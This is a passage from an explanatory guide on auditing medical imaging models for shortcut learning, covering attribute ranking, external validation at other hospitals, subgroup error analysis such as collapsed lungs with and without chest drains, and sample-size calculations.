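On the plot, year, image height and image width are far from everything else. They are unrelated to cancer but can be proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before feeding it to the networks, so the networks must have recovered the original height from some other trace in the image.

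Skin colour is fairly detectable, but in this collection it has no utility for predicting malignancy. Ranking the attributes by a plain prediction score would have misled an auditor into investigating sex before image width. The networks did better on sex (0.736) than on image width (0.510) by F1, a common measure of classification accuracy, at least partly because sex has only two possible values.

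A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself, so Drenkow and colleagues offer an optional calibration. They add an obvious artificial mark to the images, such as a watermark in a fixed position, which at first matches the label every time. They then break the match on a growing share of images to lower the mark's utility, and train a diagnostic model at each level. They test each model on one set with the same link between mark and label as in training, and on another with the link reversed, so that every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does. For a mark with the same utility as year, height or width, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the reversed set. This is an approximate worst case, because few hospitals would have a completely reversed link and a real attribute is usually harder to detect than a watermark.

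Drenkow and colleagues describe the results as hypotheses about risk. The size of a score isn't comparable from one dataset to another, so there is no general cutoff for a safe attribute. The method also can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign of disease, which should also score high on both measures. A clinician has to make that judgement, which can be contentious for an attribute such as age.

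The ranking applies only to the collection and label that produced it. In HAM10000, another set of skin lesion images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked data source first, followed by skin type, rulers and surgical ink. Skin type had no utility in ISIC 2019. Ink ranked low, but it can still be a shortcut elsewhere, as it was for the commercial network that mistook inked moles for melanomas.

### Two cheap checks

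G-AUDIT requires a trained network for every attribute. An auditor with less time can begin with a baseline that predicts the diagnosis from the metadata alone. The auditor fits a simple classifier to attributes such as age, department and scanner, then calculates its AUC on patients who weren't in its training data. The classifier should use only attributes that staff know when they take the image, since a field filled in after the diagnosis may reveal it.

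Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, compared how well hospital variables and images predicted fracture, using hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, while a model given only the image reached 0.78. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction. With data like these, even an AUC of 0.89 is not evidence that a model can detect fractures.

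The baseline can also expose combinations of variables that a one-by-one screen would miss. For example, if sick patients go to room 1 in the morning and room 2 in the afternoon, and healthy patients do the opposite, neither the room nor the time of day predicts the disease alone, but together they predict it perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression would miss this unless the auditor added a term for the combination, so it helps to try a method based on decision trees as well.

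Another quick check is to plot the images' principal components, which revealed differences between hospitals in brain MRI scans. The auditor plots each image by its first two components and colours the points by hospital or scanner in one copy and by diagnosis in another. If the points separate by scanner and not by disease, the equipment accounts for more of the variation than the illness does. In the New York films, the scanner model explained 59% of the variance in the first component and was the best predictor of eight of the first ten components.

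Well-mixed colours don't rule out a shortcut, because a network can use differences too small to appear in such a plot. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of light into tissue and records the ultrasound produced when the tissue absorbs them. The researchers plotted images of patients from two machines of the same model, and each machine's images formed a separate cluster. After they corrected for broken sensors, noise and differences in depth, the clusters moved much closer together, but a network could still tell which machine had taken an image, with an AUC of 1.0. When the network was given only patches 3 mm square, with all the wavelengths of light, its AUC was 0.98.

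### From a risk in the data to use by a model

A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that is available in the data. Badgeley and colleagues tested both whether shortcuts were available and whether models used them. They trained models on 17,587 of the New York films to predict 20 variables: fracture, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital procedure. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

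To test whether the fracture model depended on such variables, the researchers paired each of the 207 test films with fractures with the most similar film without one. Matching removes most of the link between fracture and the matched variables, so a model that relies on them should lose accuracy.

| Films in the test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Healthy films chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
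| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Many studies match only on age and sex, which would have revealed almost nothing here.

The result is striking, but the model was weak even for 2019. The researchers shrank the films to 299 by 299 pixels and ran them through a network trained on everyday photographs. They reduced its output to ten principal components, most of which reflected the scanner more than any other recorded variable, and fitted the fracture classifier to those ten numbers. This processing may have removed much of the evidence of a fracture. In addition, only 572 of the training films showed a fracture.

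The same test gave the opposite result for a hip fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched films. That model cropped each film to the hip joint, kept far more detail and had twice as many training images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on and the New York data had stronger links between fracture and hospital procedure. Still, a possible shortcut in the training data isn't enough reason to reject a model.

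Bender and colleagues trained models to recognise peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, while varying how often the diseased patients came from one machine. They measured the link between machine and disease with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each determines the other. When phi was 0 in the training data, the model performed steadily whatever the link in the test images, even though the machine remained easy to identify. When phi was −0.5, the model did well only on test images with a similar or stronger link in the same direction. At the extremes, the predictions depended entirely on the machine.

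Bias was already noticeable at a phi of 0.25 in either direction. For comparison, a letter on half the diseased films and a fifth of the healthy ones has a phi of 0.27, although its utility is only 0.05 bits. The danger also depends on how hard the disease is to recognise. Here the disease model reached an AUC of only about 0.77, while the machine could be identified unmistakably, so the shortcut was much easier to learn. Other machines may be harder to tell apart, since the two in this experiment were different versions of the same model.

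### Attributes that nobody recorded

An auditor can't calculate the utility of an attribute that isn't in the records, and the records are often incomplete or wrong. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) checked a file header field that should have given the direction of the X-ray. Only 56.5% of the images had that information, and 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side-on film as frontal.

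Mistakes in the records make a shortcut look less dangerous than it is. If a clerk in the invented hospital wrongly recorded whether the letter was present on one film in ten, the letter's measured utility would fall from 0.44 to about 0.25 bits. The letter would still be just as useful to a network, because the network's input is the film and not the clerk's record. Dropping incomplete records causes a different problem, because a missing entry may be informative. For instance, staff might skip a form for the sickest patients.

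If an auditor suspects that an attribute is a shortcut but can't look it up, they can build a detector for it instead of labelling images by hand. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, did this for contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray equipment and its settings. They split 46,894 normal chest films at random into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because none of the films showed disease, the networks could succeed only by detecting the alteration.

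Each of these "shortcut detectives" had to pass two tests before the researchers accepted it. The first used unaltered COVID-19 films from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan, where the positive and negative cases came from the same sites and period. A detective should be unable to separate these cases, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, the researchers added the alteration to only the positive films, and the AUC rose to 1.00. Adding it to only the negative films gave 0.00, which is also perfect separation, but in the opposite direction. The test on unaltered films matters because COVID-19 also changes how the lungs look, and a detective that responded to the disease would falsely indicate a shortcut.

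Zhang and colleagues then ran the certified detectives on four other COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, the detectives separated positive from negative films with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the other three, which medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that those three were free of both shortcuts. That conclusion is slightly too strong for the collection that scored 0.56 on contrast. Its confidence interval, 0.55–0.57, excludes 0.50, and they had said that a significant departure from 0.50 indicates a shortcut. The effect is small, though, and one detective scored just as high on the Henry Ford films that served as the clean reference.

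They also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections, while the Henry Ford model had 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop, since COVIDx could also differ from the other collections in ways that neither detector could recognise. To find properties that nobody has thought to record or build a detector for, the auditor has to work backwards from the model's failures, by testing it at other hospitals and searching its errors for patterns, sometimes with software that groups them automatically.

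## Testing the model at other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on data from an institution that supplied no training data. It can expose a shortcut nobody anticipated, because a feature that accompanies the disease at one hospital may not do so at another. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a 2026 review of kidney imaging, reports that most studies use data from a single hospital and that performance often drops on patients from elsewhere. Another 2026 review, *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, calls independent validation at several centres the minimum standard.

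Testing a model at another hospital is a sensible minimum, but the result is easy to misread. Performance can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and it can hold up because the same shortcut works at both hospitals.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists had reported possible pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, but only 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. The researchers trained one model on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both, and used the Indiana films only for testing. The table gives the AUC of each model.

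| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sets had a high AUC on the pooled films, but within each hospital it was about as good as the model trained there alone. In nearly three-quarters of all pairs of a diseased and a healthy film, the diseased film came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which is why the pooled AUC is high. When the researchers ranked the films by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861. An auditor who receives a pooled figure should therefore ask for the AUC within each hospital.

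A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of the Indiana films. The metal markers that show left and right were a strong clue, but removing them wouldn't have hidden which hospital a film came from. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

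A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable films came from the wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use the department to help predict the diagnosis. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images.

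To find out whether models use such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
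| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on films from the two training hospitals. None of that improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that performance there got worse, because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one around 0.732.

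The same shortage of diseased films affects the first table. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but the interval for the Mount Sinai model, 0.674 to 0.838, is compatible with anything from a slight gain to a serious loss. With healthy films plentiful, halving the interval's width would take about four times as many diseased films.

### Other reasons for a fall in performance

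A model's performance can fall even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on its original test set but 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution, whose data were collected over a longer period. Before attributing a drop in AUC to a new hospital, an auditor should check how much the AUC varies at the original one, for example by testing the model on more recent patients there.

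Differences in prevalence are the easiest to deal with. They strongly affect the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. For the pneumonia model trained on both hospitals, this was 49% at Mount Sinai and 1.3% in Indiana. Indiana's 1% prevalence accounts for most of that drop, since it would have cut the figure to under 2% even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Mount Sinai values. Prevalence doesn't directly change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, so those are the measures to compare between hospitals.

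If the AUC stays about the same but sensitivity or specificity shifts, the operating point doesn't suit the new hospital, as happened with the hip fracture detector. The model may still be relying on a shortcut, since surgical ink had much the same effect on the melanoma network.

Hospitals can also label films differently. At Mount Sinai, software labeled a film positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. To see whether this affects the AUC, the auditor can ask clinicians to relabel a sample of films from both hospitals by one rule and then recalculate it.

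The patients may also be harder to diagnose. All the Indiana films came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The auditor can compare patients of similar age and severity at the two hospitals and see whether the gap closes. Earlier treatment also matters. *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* studied a detector for lesions at the tips of tooth roots, using data from two centres, and linked the detector's performance to root-canal fillings and restorations.

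Equipment is the hardest cause to separate from a shortcut. An MRI model in the kidney review did worse on scanners not made by GE. The disease may be harder to detect in images from other machines, or the model may have learned to associate certain machines with the disease. To help tell these apart, an auditor can compare healthy patients' scores across scanners. If the images are less clear, the scores of diseased and healthy patients should move closer together. If the model uses the scanner as a shortcut, healthy patients should get higher scores on the machines that mostly scanned sick patients in the training data. Both can happen at once, so the auditor may need to edit images to settle the question.

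This check depends on records that public datasets often lack. *FAD-YOLO* (2026) describes a model for distinguishing two very early forms of lung cancer on CT. Its external set of 300 images had no information about scanner model or slice thickness, so the developers couldn't compare scans taken under the same conditions.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) traces a fall in performance to particular shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained models on COVID-19 films from one source and negative films from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In an article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington, Janizek explains that a model can succeed on such data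 by recognising the dataset and learning nothing about the disease. Methods that train a network to ignore the source don't help here, because the source and the diagnosis always change together.

The researchers built two datasets:

- Dataset I imitated the published work. Its positive films came from a collection of 408 images taken from journal figures and websites, and its negative films from 112,120 NIH images.
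- Dataset II was meant to be less confounded, with both kinds of film from the region of Valencia in Spain. The positive films came from a collection of 1,596 images from several hospitals, and the negative ones from 96,270 images taken at a single hospital over a different period.

They trained models on each dataset and tested them on new patients from the same dataset and on patients from the other. Models trained on Dataset I did well on new patients from that dataset but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II also did well on their own test patients and poorly on Dataset I, so collecting all the films in one region had not solved the problem.

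DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had a similar gap, which suggests that model complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Labeling had been a more plausible explanation because films chosen for journal figures probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

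Saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on journal figures, the corners of the film or the diaphragm.

The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa. Translating a film and then translating it back had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also altered the markers and the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 models reliably assigned the translated films to their new class, so the altered features together were enough to change the diagnosis. The test didn't measure how much each feature contributed.

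The researchers tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film and fell by a factor of almost 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's score more than the markers did, and none lowered the positive film's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive films, also raised its score.

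Shoulder position differed between positive and negative films in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would have kept part of its advantage when tested on the other dataset. Other shortcuts could carry over in the same way. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, also worked well on films from outside their training dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, for example, a model could use sex to raise its AUC on both.

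DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing alone isn't enough, and the evidence about positioning supports this. They also conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, because about half of that performance disappeared on outside data and shared shortcuts may explain some of the rest. The second conclusion is less secure because it attributes the whole loss to shortcuts, and because a network's ability to recognise a patient's sex doesn't prove that the COVID-19 models used sex in their predictions.

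Hiding everything outside the lungs doesn't remove the problem either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) did this and obtained an AUC of 0.9 on COVID-19 films from a different source, but found that the source of the images still strongly biased the results.

### Choosing hospitals that can expose a shortcut

The number of outside hospitals matters less than how the suspected shortcut relates to the disease in each one. Suppose a model relies entirely on one feature that is either present or absent. If a is the share of diseased films with the feature and b is the share of healthy films with it, then

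AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

For the letter in the invented hospital, a was 0.90 and b was 0.05. The table shows how the letter-reading model would do elsewhere.

| Test hospitals | Diseased films with the letter | Healthy films with the letter | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals with the same room schedule | 90% | 5% | 0.925 |
| One hospital that prints no letters | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| One hospital that uses the lettered room mainly for healthy outpatients | 10% | 50% | 0.30 |

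Testing at ten hospitals where the feature is linked to disease as it was in the training data would not reveal the shortcut, but testing at one where the feature is absent or the link is reversed would. The reversed case is especially informative because blurred images, careless labels and unfamiliar patients usually push the AUC towards 0.5, so a result well below 0.5 is hard to explain without a reversed shortcut. Most real models use a mixture of shortcuts and signs of disease, and their AUC may stay above 0.5 even when the link is reversed. If the AUC falls further there than where the feature is absent, that would still suggest the model uses the shortcut.

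An auditor could choose the hospitals as follows:

1. Take the highest-ranked candidate shortcuts from the scoping stage.
2. Ask each possible test hospital how many diseased and healthy films have each feature, and calculate a − b.
3. For each candidate, choose at least one hospital where a − b is close to zero or has the opposite sign from the training data.
4. Check that every hospital supplies both diseased and healthy patients, and enough diseased ones for a usefully narrow confidence interval.
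5. Include the hospital that plans to use the model, whatever its values of a − b, because its patients are the ones at risk.

The fourth step adapts DeGrave and Janizek's advice on collecting training data, reported in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. This step prevents the model from using differences between hospitals to predict the diagnosis, though the model may still use differences between rooms and scanners within a hospital.

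Testing at other hospitals won't expose every shortcut. Doctors in most places treat a large collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapse could do well almost anywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model might generalise and still have little clinical value. To catch this shortcut, the auditor needs X-rays taken before treatment, such as those of patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. The developer's own hospital may have them.

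### Whether a fair model stays fair elsewhere

A model's overall AUC may stay high at a new hospital while its errors shift from one group of patients to another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using 3,456 models trained on chest films from Boston. They measured the fairness gap, which for most tasks was the difference between two groups in the share of diseased patients the model missed. In standard models for detecting an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was about 20 percentage points. Training methods designed to remove shortcuts could close this gap on the Boston films with little loss of AUC.

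The researchers then tested the models on datasets from other institutions. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but weak in three more.

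Only one of the five outside collections recorded race, so the findings about race come from a single pair of institutions. They still justify measuring each group's errors again at every new hospital. Yang and colleagues also found that the models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new sites. A developer choosing between models that look equally fair at the original site could use this finding to favor the one with the least demographic information in its features.

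### Estimating performance without outside data

An auditor who can't get images from another hospital may still be able to estimate how far performance would fall there. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose doing this by scrambling images the auditor already has. They assume that reliable signs of disease depend on how the pixels are arranged, while differences between scanners also affect the overall mix of light and dark, which survives scrambling.

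The auditor first trains a model normally and measures its AUC on a test set from the same source. The next step is to train a second model of the same design on images whose pixels are in random order, with a new order on every pass through the data, and test it on scrambled images. With no shortcut in the overall brightness, the second model should score about 0.5. Anything above that comes off the first model's result:

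Estimated external AUC = normal AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

The researchers tried this on X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and clinical notes. The table shows some of the imaging results. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are large public collections of chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford.

| Training data | Normal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Outside data | Actual external AUC |
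|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | CheXpert | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | NIH | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | MIMIC-CXR | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 films | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Private COVID-19 films | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarred lungs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | CT scans from radiotherapy planning | 0.66 |

Across all the datasets, the normal AUC was on average 0.20 above the external AUC, while the estimate was 0.04 below it. Some individual estimates were poor, however. For CheXpert, the normal AUC was closer to the external AUC than the estimate was, and for one set of heart tracings the estimate was 0.52 when the external AUC was 0.70. The method also gives the same estimate for every outside hospital, although a model can do well at one and badly at another.

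The assumption about brightness is only partly right. Pneumonia makes the lungs whiter, so a scrambled film may retain some real evidence of disease, which would make the correction too large. But the models trained on scrambled films scored an average of only 0.52 on scrambled data from other sites, which suggests that most of what they had learned was local. Scrambling also destroys letters and chest drains, which is a more serious weakness for an audit. These take up too few pixels to change the overall brightness much, so a model could depend on them completely and still get a reassuring estimate.

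## Inspecting errors by subgroup

A model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs misses collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain. An auditor can find patterns like this by looking at the model's errors and then measuring its performance separately in groups of similar cases.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) explains how a good overall score can hide poor performance in an unlabelled subgroup, a problem called hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid tumours and hazier ones, some near the centre of the lung and some at its edge, and the overall score depends mainly on the most common kinds. Serious diseases are usually rarer than mild ones, so the patients in the neglected subgroup may be the ones whom errors would harm most.

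### From error review to subgroup tests

Liu and colleagues recommend a review of the model's errors and three kinds of subgroup test. An auditor could carry them out in this order:

1. Review every false positive and false negative beside correct cases with the same diagnosis. Note what the errors have in common, and any that are surprising, such as a missed fracture that anyone could see.
2. Test patient subgroups, using characteristics already on record, such as age, sex, ethnicity, severity of disease, other illnesses and hospital.
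3. Test clinically defined subgroups, such as fracture types or films with a chest drain. Clinicians choose these in advance with the help of the risk ranking, and they often have to label the images themselves.
4. Take any group that the error review suggests, label every test image for it, and test it in the same way.

The review needs to compare the model's errors with cases it got right. Suppose a detector misses 28 of 200 collapsed lungs, and 20 of those 28 patients (71%) had no chest drain. That figure would mean little if 71% of all 200 patients had no drain. But if only 20 of the 172 patients whose collapse the detector found (12%) had no drain, the auditor has a strong reason to check whether the detector relies on drains.

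A prediction that is right for the wrong reason is scored as correct, so the auditor won't find it among the false positives and false negatives. Those errors are mostly cases where the shortcut was absent or indicated the wrong answer, and the auditor has to infer the shortcut from them.

Reviewers can see patterns that aren't there, so it helps if they describe each image before learning whether the model got it right, noting any devices or marks, the image quality and how obvious the disease is. They should also record any reference label that looks wrong, since some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

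Testing patient subgroups takes little work when the records are good. Liu and colleagues reproduce the results of a model for diabetic eye disease in ten groups of patients from different places. Sensitivity was at least 91.8% in every group, but specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to include in a test set the information needed to identify each relevant subgroup. The auditor should also test combinations of subgroups, because a model can do badly on older women even if its results for older patients and for women look acceptable.

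Clinically defined subgroups take more work. For the Adelaide hip fracture model, a radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 fractures she classed as cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone). A list of subgroups can also go out of date when a new treatment causes unfamiliar objects to appear on the films.

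Auditors can also choose which subgroups to label based on the consequences of an error. Liu and colleagues give an example from dermatology. Steroid creams treat many non-infectious skin conditions but often make infections worse, so a model that confuses the two could lead to harmful treatment.

When the error review suggests a new group, as it did with abnormal bones in the hip audit, the auditor has to label the correct cases as well as the errors to calculate the group's error rate. The labellers shouldn't see the model's outputs, which could influence them in borderline cases.

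### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the best-known example of hidden stratification by reviewing errors. They used the NIH chest films and a publicly available model that detected 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A radiologist reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. She then labelled the test films for drains, and the researchers recalculated the AUC separately for films with and without them.

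| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall figure of 0.87 mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. A treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, while an untreated one can kill. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall figure would get a model much less useful for finding new cases than the figure suggests.

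Anyone who makes a table like this has to decide which healthy films to compare each group of diseased films with. For the letter-reading model in the invented hospital, comparing each group with all the healthy films gives an AUC of 0.975 for diseased films with the letter and 0.475 for those without it. Comparing lettered films only with lettered films, and unlettered with unlettered, gives an AUC of 0.5 in both groups. The first method shows which patients the model will miss, and the second shows whether it can detect anything besides the letter.

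The 2019 paper doesn't specify which comparison it made. If both drain figures had used all the healthy films, the overall AUC would be their average, weighted by the number of pneumothoraces in each group: 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The published figure is 0.87, so the researchers must have made a different comparison. The gap between the groups is still large, but it's harder to interpret without knowing how they calculated it.

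### The four combinations of disease and shortcut

To interpret such a gap, the auditor needs to divide the healthy films, as well as the diseased ones, by whether the shortcut is present. Here are the complete results for the invented detector that missed 28 of 200 collapsed lungs.

| Films | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 20 | 50% |
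| No collapse, drain | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No collapse, no drain | 760 | 38 | 5% |

The detector misses half of the untreated collapses, which matter most because they are what it is meant to find. Its overall sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 93% still look respectable because these cases have little effect on them. If the detector missed all 40 untreated collapses, its sensitivity would still be 76%.

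In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, sensitivity would fall to 50% and specificity would rise to 95%. Staff would see fewer false alarms than they expected from the test, so they would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

Any wrong-reason predictions are among the 152 treated collapses that the detector flagged. If the detector recognised a collapse equally well in both groups, it would have flagged only about 80 of the 160 treated patients without using the drain. The other 72 flagged patients would be wrong-reason predictions. This is a rough estimate, because treated and untreated collapses may not be equally easy to see.

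The healthy films with drains help to test that alternative. They might come from patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have the drain in. The detector flags 50% of them, against 5% of other healthy films. Untreated collapses being smaller and harder to see would not explain this difference. Before concluding that the detector relies on the drain, the auditor should check whether these films show a little remaining air around the lung or share some other feature, such as a "portable" marker.

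### Gaps that arise without a shortcut

A model's errors may differ between subgroups because it uses a shortcut, or because the disease is more common or harder to see in one group.

A difference in prevalence can create a gap in positive predictive value, as it did between Mount Sinai and Indiana. In the chest-drain study, positive predictive value was 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for those without. This gap is weak evidence of a shortcut, because pneumothorax is probably much more common among patients with drains. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups would produce the same values if 53% of the films with drains and 16% of those without showed a pneumothorax.

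Some groups also contain more difficult cases than others. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a model designed to find moderate and large pneumothoraces, whose developers warned users not to rely on it for small ones. At its specificity of 97%, only 12.5% of its positive calls would be correct if 1% of patients had a pneumothorax of any size. That implies a sensitivity of about 42% when small ones are included. A hospital that sees mainly small pneumothoraces would therefore get poor results even if the model used no shortcut. The lower sensitivity for subtle hip fractures could also be due to harder cases rather than a shortcut, although a doctor would still want to know about it.

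Wrong labels can also create a gap between subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model on MURA, a public collection of X-rays of arms and hands, to separate normal from abnormal films. Its AUC was 0.98 for films showing metal hardware but 0.76 for films showing degenerative joint disease. When a radiologist reviewed the collection, only 60% of the films with degenerative disease had the label "abnormal". So the model had learned from many wrong labels, and testing it against the same labels would have counted some of its correct answers as errors.

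To tell whether a model misses more cases in one subgroup because they are harder or because it relies on a shortcut, the auditor can compare similarly severe cases. For pneumothorax, a radiologist would measure the size of each collapse, and the auditor would compare the model's sensitivity with and without drains among collapses of similar size. Size could bias the original comparison in either direction, since doctors tend to put drains into patients with large collapses, but the drain then shrinks the collapse.

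### How many cases a subgroup needs

The most important subgroup is often the smallest, so the auditor should work out how many cases it needs before collecting any. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d around an expected sensitivity p, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the expected sensitivity is 80%, estimating a subgroup's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 62 diseased cases (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, rounded up). A margin of 5 points requires about 246. Healthy films don't count towards either total.

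If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and one film in 20 shows a collapse, an auditor needs about 310 collapsed lungs, or 6,200 films, to find 62 untreated collapses. It's usually quicker to search the hospital's reports for films taken before the drain went in. Selecting cases this way doesn't bias sensitivity as long as the search doesn't favour obvious collapses, but it makes the positive predictive value meaningless.

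Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes more cases per group than measuring it in one. With 62 diseased cases in each group and a sensitivity of around 80% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the auditor could easily miss a true gap of 10. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 123 diseased cases per group.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for sensitivities close to 0% or 100%. The auditor can use the Wilson interval instead, which most statistics software provides. For the 38 subtle hip fractures, the Wilson interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The range is wide but doesn't reach the overall sensitivity of 98.1%. Perfect results in a small group aren't very reassuring, because a model with a true sensitivity of only 74% would find ten out of ten cases about one time in 20.

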